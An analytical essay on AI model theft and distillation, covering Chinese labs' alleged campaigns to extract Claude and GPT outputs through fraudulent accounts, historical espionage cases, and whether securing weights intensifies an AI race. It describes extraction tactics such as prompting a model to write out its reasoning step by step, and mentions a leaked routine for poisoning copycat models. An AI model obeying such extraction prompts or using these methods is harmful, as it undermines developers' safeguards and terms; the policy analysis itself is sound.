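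The value of a theft therefore depends on its timing. Stealing the reasoning method in late 2023 could have given a rival up to a year's head start over other followers. By the day OpenAI released o1, the theft would have gained the rival very little, because it would still have needed perhaps three months for a new training run, and DeepSeek matched the result in four.

Developers can't learn everything they need from published papers and rumours, though. Epoch AI observes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. If papers and rumours were enough, they could skip many of those experiments.

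### Are secrets worth more than a bigger cluster?

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than having a chip cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He thought that stealing the secrets behind them would be worth at least as much to China as a cluster ten times larger, and that losing those secrets would hurt the United States more than weak chip controls.

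His argument starts from an efficiency gain of about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2x, per year. If American companies were years ahead and kept their methods secret, these gains would compound. At that rate, two years of exclusive progress would give them a 10x advantage, and four years would give them 100x. He expected such long leads because the leading companies had stopped publishing and because ordinary training on internet text would soon run out of data. Whoever invented the next approach would then have an advantage that rivals could not match by buying more chips. He suspected that this approach would involve synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

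Buck doubts that the companies' secret insights give them much of an advantage. He notes that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, although their developers use less compute and worse data. He estimates that working inside a leading AI company is currently worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. At 3x a year, 2.5 months of progress is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much compute, and at 16x a year, about 1.8 times.

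This only partly answers Aschenbrenner, because Buck was estimating how useful the information is for making AI safe. Buck also hears a lot of industry news, so a researcher in Beijing might learn much more from the same access. He acknowledges in a footnote that open-weight developers probably trained on the outputs of closed models, which would make the open-weight developers' methods look better than they are.

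The size of the Chinese lag is a rough test of how much secret methods contribute. By RAND's figures, the effective compute of leading companies grows about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with the same methods and a fifth of the training compute would trail by about seven months. If the leader also had secret methods worth a factor of ten, the lag would be about 17 months. The actual lag is closer to half a year, so a tenfold secret advantage today seems unlikely, unless training on the leaders' outputs hides much of the gap or the training compute gap is much smaller than fivefold.

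Aschenbrenner would explain the short lag by saying that the secrets leaked. He forecast in 2024 that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, which means by June 2026. The kind of breakthrough he had in mind reached China sooner than he expected, when DeepSeek released a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning seven months after his essays. But this does not show theft. Epoch AI's essay attributes DeepSeek's speed to fast software progress and probably to heavy use of other models' outputs, and OpenAI's own product had already revealed that the method worked. Outsiders usually cannot tell from a finished model whether an idea was stolen or rediscovered, so the forecast of a leak remains unproven. Aschenbrenner also expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. They are not years ahead, but they may not have kept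 their secrets.

His claim would be much more plausible if AI sped up research tenfold. Six secret months would then contain five years of ordinary progress, which at 3x a year is worth about 240 times as much compute. Buck expects more secrecy in that case, because a company that is clearly ahead has less reason to release its models and there may be less gossip. But methods might not improve as fast as research speeds up. If the biggest gains still come from larger training runs, as Epoch AI suspects in its essay, a leader with a fixed supply of chips would run out of those gains long before it reached 240x.

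## Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can learn from a leading model without breaking into its developer's network. In *distillation*, a developer puts many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, gave the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers faster, cheaper models.

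The student has its own architecture and weights, and it learns only what shows in the teacher's answers. A distiller therefore learns little about how the teacher was trained. The distiller also needs a decent starting model and chips to train it. But the teacher generates its answers on its developer's chips, which helps a distiller that is short of chips.

A company that distils its own model can see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. An outside customer usually sees only the words the teacher produces, so the student learns less from each answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes several ways Chinese developers made up for this. They collected good answers to train on directly. They had Claude grade answers against written criteria and used the grades to guide the student's training. They also asked Claude to imagine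 the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step, so the student could learn the method as well as the answer. Distillers can also have the teacher generate tens of thousands of practice tasks.

A distiller can start only once the teacher is released, but it can then move fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the leader keeps a finished model in-house for two months, as ChinaTalk estimates, and the distiller needs three more to collect answers and train, the student arrives five months after the leader finished the teacher. A spy who could copy the internal weights would avoid both delays.

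### The American allegations

American officials have accused DeepSeek of distillation since 2025, when David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that it had used OpenAI's models. In a February 2026 letter, OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs of further attempts and mentioned "new, obfuscated methods" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

Anthropic published a much more detailed report on 23 February. It said three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

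| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, computer vision, operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its post describes this evidence but does not include the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution from the post. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports tighter chip controls, which it says the findings justify.

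The White House followed on 23 April with a memo from Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, but named no company. He also conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. He said they can still look competitive on selected benchmarks at a lower cost, according to the Tribune's *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms*. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

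On 8 September, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI) released *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies named earlier. It says the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean it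 directed them.

Some of the advisory's details cannot be right. It says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It also says that DeepSeek used Claude 3.7 to train V3 and R1, which were both released before Claude 3.7, though it may mean later versions of V3 and R1. The models it lists for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

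The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. Those are good evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, but they don't measure how much the data improved their models.

### China's reply

The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the ministry also said American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models, and that it called the geographic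 limits in American user agreements unfair. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The ministry is right that distillation is common and that Western companies learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes how a Western lab lawfully used Moonshot's Kimi in developing a model called Inkling. The maker of the coding tool Cursor has also acknowledged basing a product on a Chinese open model, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, but building on published weights is not distillation.

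The two sides mainly dispute access. Moonshot publishes its weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train rival models on their outputs. Lambert's *The Distillation Panic* (2026) argues that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard training method with abusive ways of getting the data, such as false identities and prompts that trick a model into revealing its reasoning. The ministry's complaint about unfair terms at least addresses access. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, the companies knew they were not allowed access, because otherwise they would not have needed thousands of fraudulent accounts.

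### How much it helps

The cleanest test of how much a teacher's answers help would be to train the same model twice, once with them and once without, but no developer appears to have published such a test on a frontier model. DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities, shows that distillation can work very well for a small model on standard tasks. That result is little evidence of how close a rival can get to the best model.

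The best available figure is Epoch AI's guess that training on stronger models' outputs shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold. At RAND's growth rate for effective compute, 15-fold a year, a follower with the same methods and a compute gap of G trails by

12 × ln G / ln 15 months.

The table starts from a tenfold gap and divides it by what distillation might be worth.

| Distillation is worth | Remaining gap | Lag |
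|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10x | 10 months |
| 2x as much compute | 5x | 7 months |
| 3x | 3.3x | 5 months |
| 5x | 2x | 3 months |

The actual lag of about half a year would be consistent with a two- to threefold benefit from copying, which would shorten the lag by three to five months. This rough estimate is too high if the gap in training compute is smaller than tenfold or if Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently, and too low if the leaders have valuable secret methods that the followers lack.

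Several analysts think distillation has contributed less to Chinese progress than the US government says. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimates that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its V4 model and were probably the work of a small team. It considers distillation by Moonshot and MiniMax much broader. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) calls frontier outputs an excellent way to give a model its first reasoning skills, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Sequoia Capital says Chinese labs also have world-class researchers, substantial compute and strong pre-trained models of their own. But these writers cannot see the Chinese companies' training data. Anthropic, which can see the companies' requests to its models, says that Chinese advances depend "in significant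 part" on American models. Both views could be right about different companies, since MiniMax sent about 85 times as many requests as DeepSeek.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had little more than a month to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. That is enough time for some late post-training but not for building a model around the data. Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry made a similar argument in July, citing the close release dates of Chinese and American models as evidence against reliance on distillation. The argument holds for Fable 5 but not for distillation in general, because the US agencies say Moonshot had been learning from older Claude and GPT models for a year.

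K3's uneven results are also what one would expect from a distilled model. It did very well at front-end coding, and anyone can ask Claude to write thousands of web pages. It did far worse than the best American models at simulated network attacks. American developers try to stop their models from carrying out attacks for strangers, so a distiller would find few good examples to copy. The pattern is only suggestive, because Moonshot may have put less work into cyber skills.

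### Can a distiller overtake its teacher?

Epoch AI argues that a developer with less compute can overtake the frontier only by improving its algorithms and data faster than its rivals. Training on the outputs of rivals' models mainly helps it catch up, although catching up makes it easier to overtake them later.

A student that only imitates its teacher will rarely do better than it, but distillers do more than imitate. The US agencies say that Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each American model, and a student could combine one teacher's coding with another's writing. It can also surpass its teachers by practising on tasks whose answers a computer can check. But the leader can practise on the same kinds of task, with more chips and a better model to start from. If the student is finished five months after its teacher, the leader's effective compute will have grown about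 threefold in that time at RAND's rates. To get ahead, the distiller would need methods or data of its own that improve its model by more than this extra compute improves the leader's.

Distillers might overtake a leader that paused training for half a year but kept selling its best model. They would come close to that model's level by training on its outputs, and their own research could then take them past it.

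### If the answers stop coming

Developers who lost access would keep the student models they had already trained and the answers they had collected, and could use each student to train its successors. Chinese developers could also distil from other models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, says the best open-weight models are now strong enough that a developer does not need access to Claude or GPT, and suggests that they may be easier to distil from because anyone can modify them.

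Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most. Large technology companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos, and Chinese data vendors would supply what the others lacked. By the calculation above, a developer for which distillation was as useful as tripling its compute would see its lag grow from five months towards ten if it found no substitute. That is close to the nine-month estimate that Tom's Hardware cited, which also allowed for tighter rules on renting chips. The increase would probably be smaller, because developers could still use open-weight models as teachers and buy data.

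Withholding a model entirely is a stronger barrier, because distillers need access to its outputs. Interconnected doubts that even this would change much, since some Chinese labs do not need distillation. That is reasonable for ordinary products. But if a leading lab withheld a model that made its own research several times faster, it would pull ahead while distillers learned from its older products. Their only quick way to get the withheld model would be to steal it.

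### Proposed legal answers

The American companies complain that distillers broke their terms of use, but those terms are hard to enforce against a company in Beijing, so Washington has looked at other penalties. In his memo, Kratsios promised to share intelligence with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web notes that the memo was a policy statement with no sanctions attached. In June President Trump also ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

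The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go further. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed it unanimously in April. Sanctions would matter more to companies that want foreign customers than to those that work mainly for the Chinese state. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's plans will frighten Chinese labs at all. Lambert worries about their domestic effect, because the measures target American companies that build on Chinese models.

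The security agencies also want AI companies to act themselves. Their suggestions, according to Help Net Security, include checking customers' identities more strictly, limiting how deeply a model reasons for suspected distillers, and quietly sending them to a weaker model. Worse answers make worse training data, but the agencies acknowledge that the Chinese campaigns already test the quality of what they receive. The Next Web raises a more serious objection, that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing it.

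### What distillation is good for

Distillation is more useful than theft to a company that wants users, because it produces a student model with its own weights, which the company can sell or publish under its own name. An army or intelligence service can also use a distilled model, for example to write software or sort through intercepted messages. A lag of several months would matter little for such routine work. Anthropic warns that foreign developers could pass distilled abilities to military, intelligence and surveillance systems without the safeguards that American companies build in.

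The limits of distillation would matter a great deal to a state that hoped to win by surprise. A distilled model contains abilities that the leader has had for months and sells to the public, so the leader can prepare for them. Distillation also cannot copy a model that its developer keeps for its own research, or skills that the developer's safeguards block.

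## Whether a thief can use what is stolen: the evidence from past espionage

Stealing what distillation cannot provide helps only if the thief can use it, and that often requires *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people gain from practice and that documents do not fully convey. Lohn's example is the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Someone with stolen designs would still struggle to build one, and keeping it running takes teams of engineers with decades of experience.

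A thief's ability to supply the missing skill depends on its *absorptive capacity*, which is how well a company or country can recognise, understand and use valuable outside knowledge. People mostly acquire this ability by doing similar work themselves, so the thieves that are furthest behind often have the most trouble learning from what they steal.

Many scholars conclude that copying rarely lets the copier catch up for long, because the copier lacks part of the maker's knowledge, spends years rebuilding it, and finishes after the maker has moved on to something better. The Soviet atomic bomb fits this view least well, because the Soviet Union did catch up.

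### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States dropped two on Japan. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the Soviet spies in the American bomb programme, names the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall as the two most important. They and other spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods of separating uranium, data on plutonium and plans of the Oak Ridge plant.

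The most useful stolen pages described the plutonium bomb. The simplest kind of atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another to form a mass large enough for a chain reaction. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki used explosives to squeeze a core from all sides, making it denser so that it needed less material. Plutonium was also easier to obtain than uranium-235. Soviet intelligence received this design from two spies separately. The second source helped because the leaders of the Soviet project worried that the FBI had planted false papers, and they had reason to expect execution if the first test failed. They copied the design for their first bomb.

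The same study concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without spying. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), put the likely date at 1951 or 1952, so the spies would have saved two or three years. Nobody can measure the time saved precisely, partly because the United States made much of the information public itself. Days after Hiroshima it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project, which Soviet managers used as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of new engineers and workers.

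The supply of uranium also limited how fast the Soviet project could go. The United States and Britain had worked to buy up the world's high-grade ore. Separating enough uranium-235 from the poorer Soviet ore would have been slow and expensive, but the ore was good enough for making plutonium in reactors. The stolen design therefore helped Soviet scientists build a plutonium bomb, the kind they had suitable ore for.

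Holloway also reports that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that about a hundred tonnes of uranium oxide, which Soviet teams had found in defeated Germany, saved a year in building the first production reactor. If both estimates are right, this uranium saved a third to a half as much time as all the spies together. The spies could deliver thousands of pages but only traces of bomb material. One handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-235, while the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms.

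The Soviet Union kept pace with the United States afterwards mainly because it had strong physicists of its own, who could check the stolen material and build on it, and because it spent enormous sums on its nuclear industry. Espionage had little to do with it. A state that can already destroy an attacker's cities also gains much less from further improvements to its arsenal, even if the other side has more warheads.

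### East German industry

The best measurement of the value of espionage comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants sent from the West. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to test whether East German industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts. An earlier draft (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) reports 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. For each item, the service recorded the date, the source and keywords describing the contents.

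The two economists matched the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries where possible, and counted how much information each industry received. They calculated each industry's total factor productivity, which is its output from a given amount of labour and capital. Then they compared the information that arrived over three years with the change in the productivity gap over the next three. They adjusted for each country's patents, the initial size of the gap, and differences between industries and years.

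The result would be misleading if East Germany had sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up or fall behind anyway. The economists therefore repeated the analysis twice, once using only the differences in information that came from informants already active in 1970, and once using only those that came from informants who stopped reporting. Both versions gave larger effects. The economists also checked whether East German espionage predicted how fast industries in 18 other countries caught up with West Germany's. In almost every case it did not, as expected, because those countries never received the material.

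The published article estimates that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The draft puts West German productivity in 1989 at almost three times the East German level. Together, these figures imply that East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry, and would have been about 30% as productive without the spies. The draft estimates a much smaller effect, with the gap of 189% growing by only 6.3 percentage points without espionage, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. By either estimate, East Germany was still far behind after two decades of systematic theft.

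Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality items. Industries that were already close to the West German level gained the most, which fits the idea of absorptive capacity. About two-thirds of the items that could be assigned to an industry concerned computers and electronics, yet in 1989 West Germany was still about five times as productive in that industry. The draft estimates that without the spies it would have been more than six and a half times as productive. In electronics, therefore, espionage mainly stopped East Germany from falling further behind.

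East German state companies could request the technology they wanted stolen. In November 1986, the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. In 1988, two informants supplied the technology, information about manufacturing and a sample. Japanese companies were already mass-producing such chips by then.

The draft also finds that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research, as measured by patent applications. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the whole programme a failure, because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that good science needs. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success. Their data support that view for productivity up to 1989, but cannot show what East German scientists would have achieved later if the state had relied on them more.

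### The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

In the late 1960s, the Soviet government decided that the country and its allies would build computers compatible with IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The main attraction was that compatible machines could run the many programs IBM and its customers had already written. Soviet programmers would have needed years to write equivalents. Sergei Lebedev, the leading Soviet computer designer, opposed the decision because he wanted to continue with Soviet designs.

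The programs were easy to copy exactly, but the machines were harder because Soviet and East European factories had to make their own circuits, disk drives and printers. The first models came out only in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling System/360's successor, System/370, which the Soviet bloc went on to copy too. East Germany took part in the project, and by 1970 its engineers had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen foreign computers, including an IBM 360, according to Glitz and Meyersson. In 1973, the Dresden company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

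Critics blame the decision to copy IBM's computers for the weakness of Soviet computing in the following decades. They may be right, but original Soviet designs would have relied on the same poor components. The decision gave the Soviet bloc a common family of computers with plenty of software. It also tied the bloc to IBM's timetable, since the bloc could copy a machine only after IBM had built it.

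### Chinese fighter aircraft

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (International Security, 2019) that copying advanced weapons has become much harder over the past century. They compare Germany's effort to match the British battleship HMS Dreadnought with China's effort to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Britain launched Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships within a few years because its steel, gun and engine makers already had most of the necessary skills. China spent far longer trying to match the F-22, despite extensive espionage, including the theft of design data by hackers. Its J-20 entered service about 12 years after the F-22, and early versions flew with Russian engines because Chinese ones were not good enough.

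The article's explanation is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A change to one part can affect many others, and a small flaw in the surface can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Large organisations and their staff hold the knowledge of how to make everything work together, so a hacker who copies the design files gets only part of that knowledge.

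China has since built the J-20 in large numbers and fitted later versions with Chinese engines. The case is therefore better evidence of a long delay than of permanent inferiority, which is consistent with the "yet" in the paper's title. Outsiders cannot compare the two aircraft in combat, so any judgement about the remaining gap is partly a guess.

### The Google engineer

The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved the hardware and software used to train models rather than the models themselves. According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, its network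 cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document he circulated in November 2023, which mentions Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and adds "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

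In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the trade-secret counts and in September sentenced Ding to about a year in prison.

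AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four companies that it linked to the start-up's funding. One of them, MiraclePlus, denies having invested.

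Ding had an advantage over a hacker because he had more than four years of experience at Google. Even so, The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* describes Zhisuan's product as a software platform for training AI models, which is much less than the supercomputer he had promised. But he had only a start-up's resources and little time, because prosecutors charged him in March 2024, about three months after he resigned. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A government with the same files, more chips and hundreds of engineers might have done far better, so the case is weak evidence about theft by a state.

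### Stolen weights compared with stolen blueprints

A thief who steals a model's weights has the finished product, whereas one who steals a blueprint still has to make what it describes. The closest precedent among these cases is IBM's software, which also worked when copied. A much older one dates from the sixth century, when two monks smuggled silkworm eggs from China to the Byzantine Empire, which Glitz and Meyersson describe as breaking the Chinese monopoly on silk production. The Byzantines needed mulberry leaves to feed the worms, but the worms made the silk themselves.

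Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore applies only weakly to a finished model. A larger model takes longer to copy, but the copy is just as exact, whereas copying a fighter means manufacturing all 300,000 of its parts. A thief without the developer's software for running the model still has work to do, but far less than developing a fighter engine would take.

The argument applies much better to the thief's next model. Training one takes judgement about data, experience of what goes wrong in large training runs, and research taste, which is a sense of which ideas are worth trying. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies cannot easily transfer this taste, so they will help a laggard less if it is a large part of the leader's advantage. The paper leaves open whether the best researchers have much better taste than their closest competitors. Soviet intelligence could also bring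 home people who had worked on the American project, but it did not fully trust them, which made them less useful.

Tacit knowledge would probably hold China back less than it held back East Germany. Chinese developers already train models that trail the best American ones by about half a year, so they probably have most of the necessary experience. East German industries gained most from espionage where they were already close to the frontier, as Chinese AI companies are now. A stolen model might also supply some of the judgement these companies lack. *TasteVal* found that newer AI systems are better at choosing experiments, so a thief with the leader's best model could ask it for advice that spies in 1945 could not have sent to Moscow.

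East Germany relied on spies at the expense of domestic research, but Chinese AI companies seem less likely to do so because they compete with one another and would lose customers if they stopped innovating. A single national project that received every new American model from spies might find it harder to justify using scarce chips on its own ideas.

The Soviet Union's lasting equality after 1949 is also a poor guide to what a stolen model would achieve, because its copied bomb still deterred attackers years later. A stolen model loses most of its value in the race when the leader finishes the next one, as the Soviet bloc's copies of System/360 did when IBM moved on to newer computers.

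### Chips in the place of uranium

Chips, like uranium, cannot be sent electronically, and a thief's supply of them limits what it can do with everything else it steals. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that restricting information and restricting materials might reinforce each other. The Western monopoly on good uranium ore was less effective because spies had revealed a bomb design that suited poor ore. Similarly, a stolen method that cut the compute needed to train or run a model would weaken American chip controls.

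Advanced chips are harder to replace than uranium, however. The Soviet Union could look for ore in its own territory and in the countries it occupied. China has to build factories for its chips, and the machines in them depend on the kind of tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli describe. If Ding had taken Google's chip designs to Zhisuan, the company would still have needed a factory that could make the chips. Huawei's small output suggests that such factories improve slowly, even with government support.

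In another respect, chips are a weaker barrier than uranium was. Soviet spies obtained only micrograms of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb, but smugglers bring AI chips into China in bulk, and each chip adds a little to its owner's computing power.

A stolen bomb design and a stolen model also differ in how much material or computing power a thief needs to use them. A Nagasaki-type bomb takes about six kilograms of plutonium, and a state with a few dozen bombs can deter most attacks. In an AI race, the leader's stock of chips keeps growing, so a thief with a fixed stock falls further behind each year. Chip controls can therefore limit a thief for longer than the ore monopoly limited the Soviet Union, if the United States enforces them. They do much less against a thief who needs only a few answers from the model.

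### Know-how that becomes a file

In the historical cases, much of the most valuable knowledge stayed in people's heads. Lohn expects AI to change this. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, work best with plenty of information, so companies and governments are turning their procedures and experience into digital records. Some users already keep "memory palaces", searchable archives of verbatim conversations. Lohn warns that hackers will be able to copy a growing share of what makes an organisation work.

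Such records would be small enough to steal. An hour of continuous speech is about 9,000 words, or roughly 50 kilobytes of text. If a thousand researchers talked without a break for 2,000 working hours a year, the transcripts would fill about 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of a trillion weights stored at one byte each. The 10,000 pages that spies took from the American bomb programme would fill perhaps 30 megabytes. Reading 100 gigabytes of text would once have been difficult, but a thief can now have an AI model search it.

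Recording what people say does not capture everything they know. An engineer may sense that a training run is about to fail without being able to explain why. But agents leave a fuller record than people do, because a company can log every command, failed experiment and correction. Claude sessions at Anthropic often stop to wait for human input, and each reply records an expert's judgement in writing. Earlier engineers would have kept that judgement to themselves or passed it on in conversation.

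Code for working with agents can also leak accidentally, and a thief with stolen weights might otherwise have to write much of it. Lohn mentions a leak of Anthropic's code in the spring of 2026, which included a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product.

Lohn's warning is a forecast, and he gives no example of a thief who has built something difficult from such records. It applies only to the extent that companies keep the records where one intruder can reach them. Developers could delete old logs or split them between systems, but this would make their agents less useful. Ding took his files in 2022 and 2023, before agents did much of the work at AI companies. An employee with similar access today might also be able to take logs showing how engineers and agents built the system, what broke and how they fixed it.

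## Whether protecting the weights slows a race or speeds it up

If a rival can catch up by stealing the weights, preventing theft ought to give the leader more time and less reason to hurry. But several people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI fear that strong security could intensify a race, because it makes winning more valuable and leaves each side unsure what the other has.

Much of the argument took place in a thread on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. Trevor Levin (tlevin), who works for a funder of AI safety projects, had proposed two requirements for developers of any model that could dramatically speed up AI research. First, they should tell the public that the model exists, publish at least an edited version of their case that it is safe, and let outside researchers test it. Second, they should prevent its theft, since several rivals with the same model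 would all feel pressure to rush. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that he did not know whether guarding models against theft would make a race better or worse.

### A lead that lasts is worth more

A *moat* is whatever keeps competitors from copying a company's advantage. The moat argument against strong security has four steps:

1. How hard a racer tries depends on how much better it is to win than to lose.
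2. If the loser can soon steal the winner's model, the winner is not ahead for long and the loser is not behind for long, so winning is only slightly better than losing.
3. Strong security makes the winner's lead last.
4. Strong security therefore gives both sides more reason to race.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the only racer with the best AI gains 10 points a month and its rival loses 15. If the lead lasts 18 months, the difference between winning and losing is 25 × 18 = 450 points. If the loser can steal the model after two months, the difference is only 50. A racer that raised its chance of winning by ten percentage points, for instance by skipping safety tests, would gain 45 points on average in the first case and 5 in the second, so it would accept much more danger in the first.

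*Peter Jordan's quick takes* argues that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive, because fewer actors can steal what the racer has paid for. If anyone could steal any model, Jordan reasons, only a philanthropist would pay to develop advanced AI. If nobody could, the first company or country to succeed could dominate all the others, so everyone would have a huge incentive to race. The real world lies between these extremes, because states could almost certainly steal from the biggest developers but most private individuals could not.

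Whether protecting the weights speeds up a race depends partly on whom it keeps out. A company earns money by keeping its model away from competitors who could sell the same thing, but a foreign intelligence service cannot sell a stolen model openly without exposing the theft. Shutting out Chinese spies would therefore add little to a company's expected profits. The risk of theft by states also doesn't seem to have held companies back. OpenAI and Anthropic have sharply raised their spending on compute, although their security reportedly leaves them vulnerable to theft by the most capable states.

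Governments that care about military power have more reason to think in terms of moats, but a government might also badly want even a short lead. If winning the race in the example above also brought an immediate, irreversible gain of 1,000 points, the difference between winning and losing would be 1,450 points with security and 1,050 without. Security would then raise the stakes by a bit over a third, instead of multiplying them by nine. The moat argument is therefore weakest where people most fear a decisive strategic advantage.

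### What a rival cannot see

Habryka accepts the moat argument but thinks fear matters more, because a cautious state prepares for the worst its rival might have as well as for what it probably has. In his example, two equally matched sides each see a 30% chance that the other is substantially ahead. If both consider that possibility very bad, both invest more. Each then sees the other investing more and increases its own investment again, although neither wanted to escalate and their estimates were right on average.

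A state that has stolen its rival's model no longer has to guess how capable it is. Habryka suspects that the best stable outcome is one in which the major nations have access to one another's models. He worries less about smaller thieves, because they would need to spend hundreds of millions on compute to do anything dangerous and would struggle to hide it. He is unsure how much computing power dangerous uses would take, and network attacks, at least, need little. Another participant objected that someone who wants a biological weapon needs the model only long enough to extract the recipe. Habryka replied that the harm from such weapons is vastly smaller than the risk of human extinction, which he expects to come from an AI that wants to kill people, not from people misusing one. That reply does not address the concerns of anyone who also wants to prevent lesser catastrophes.

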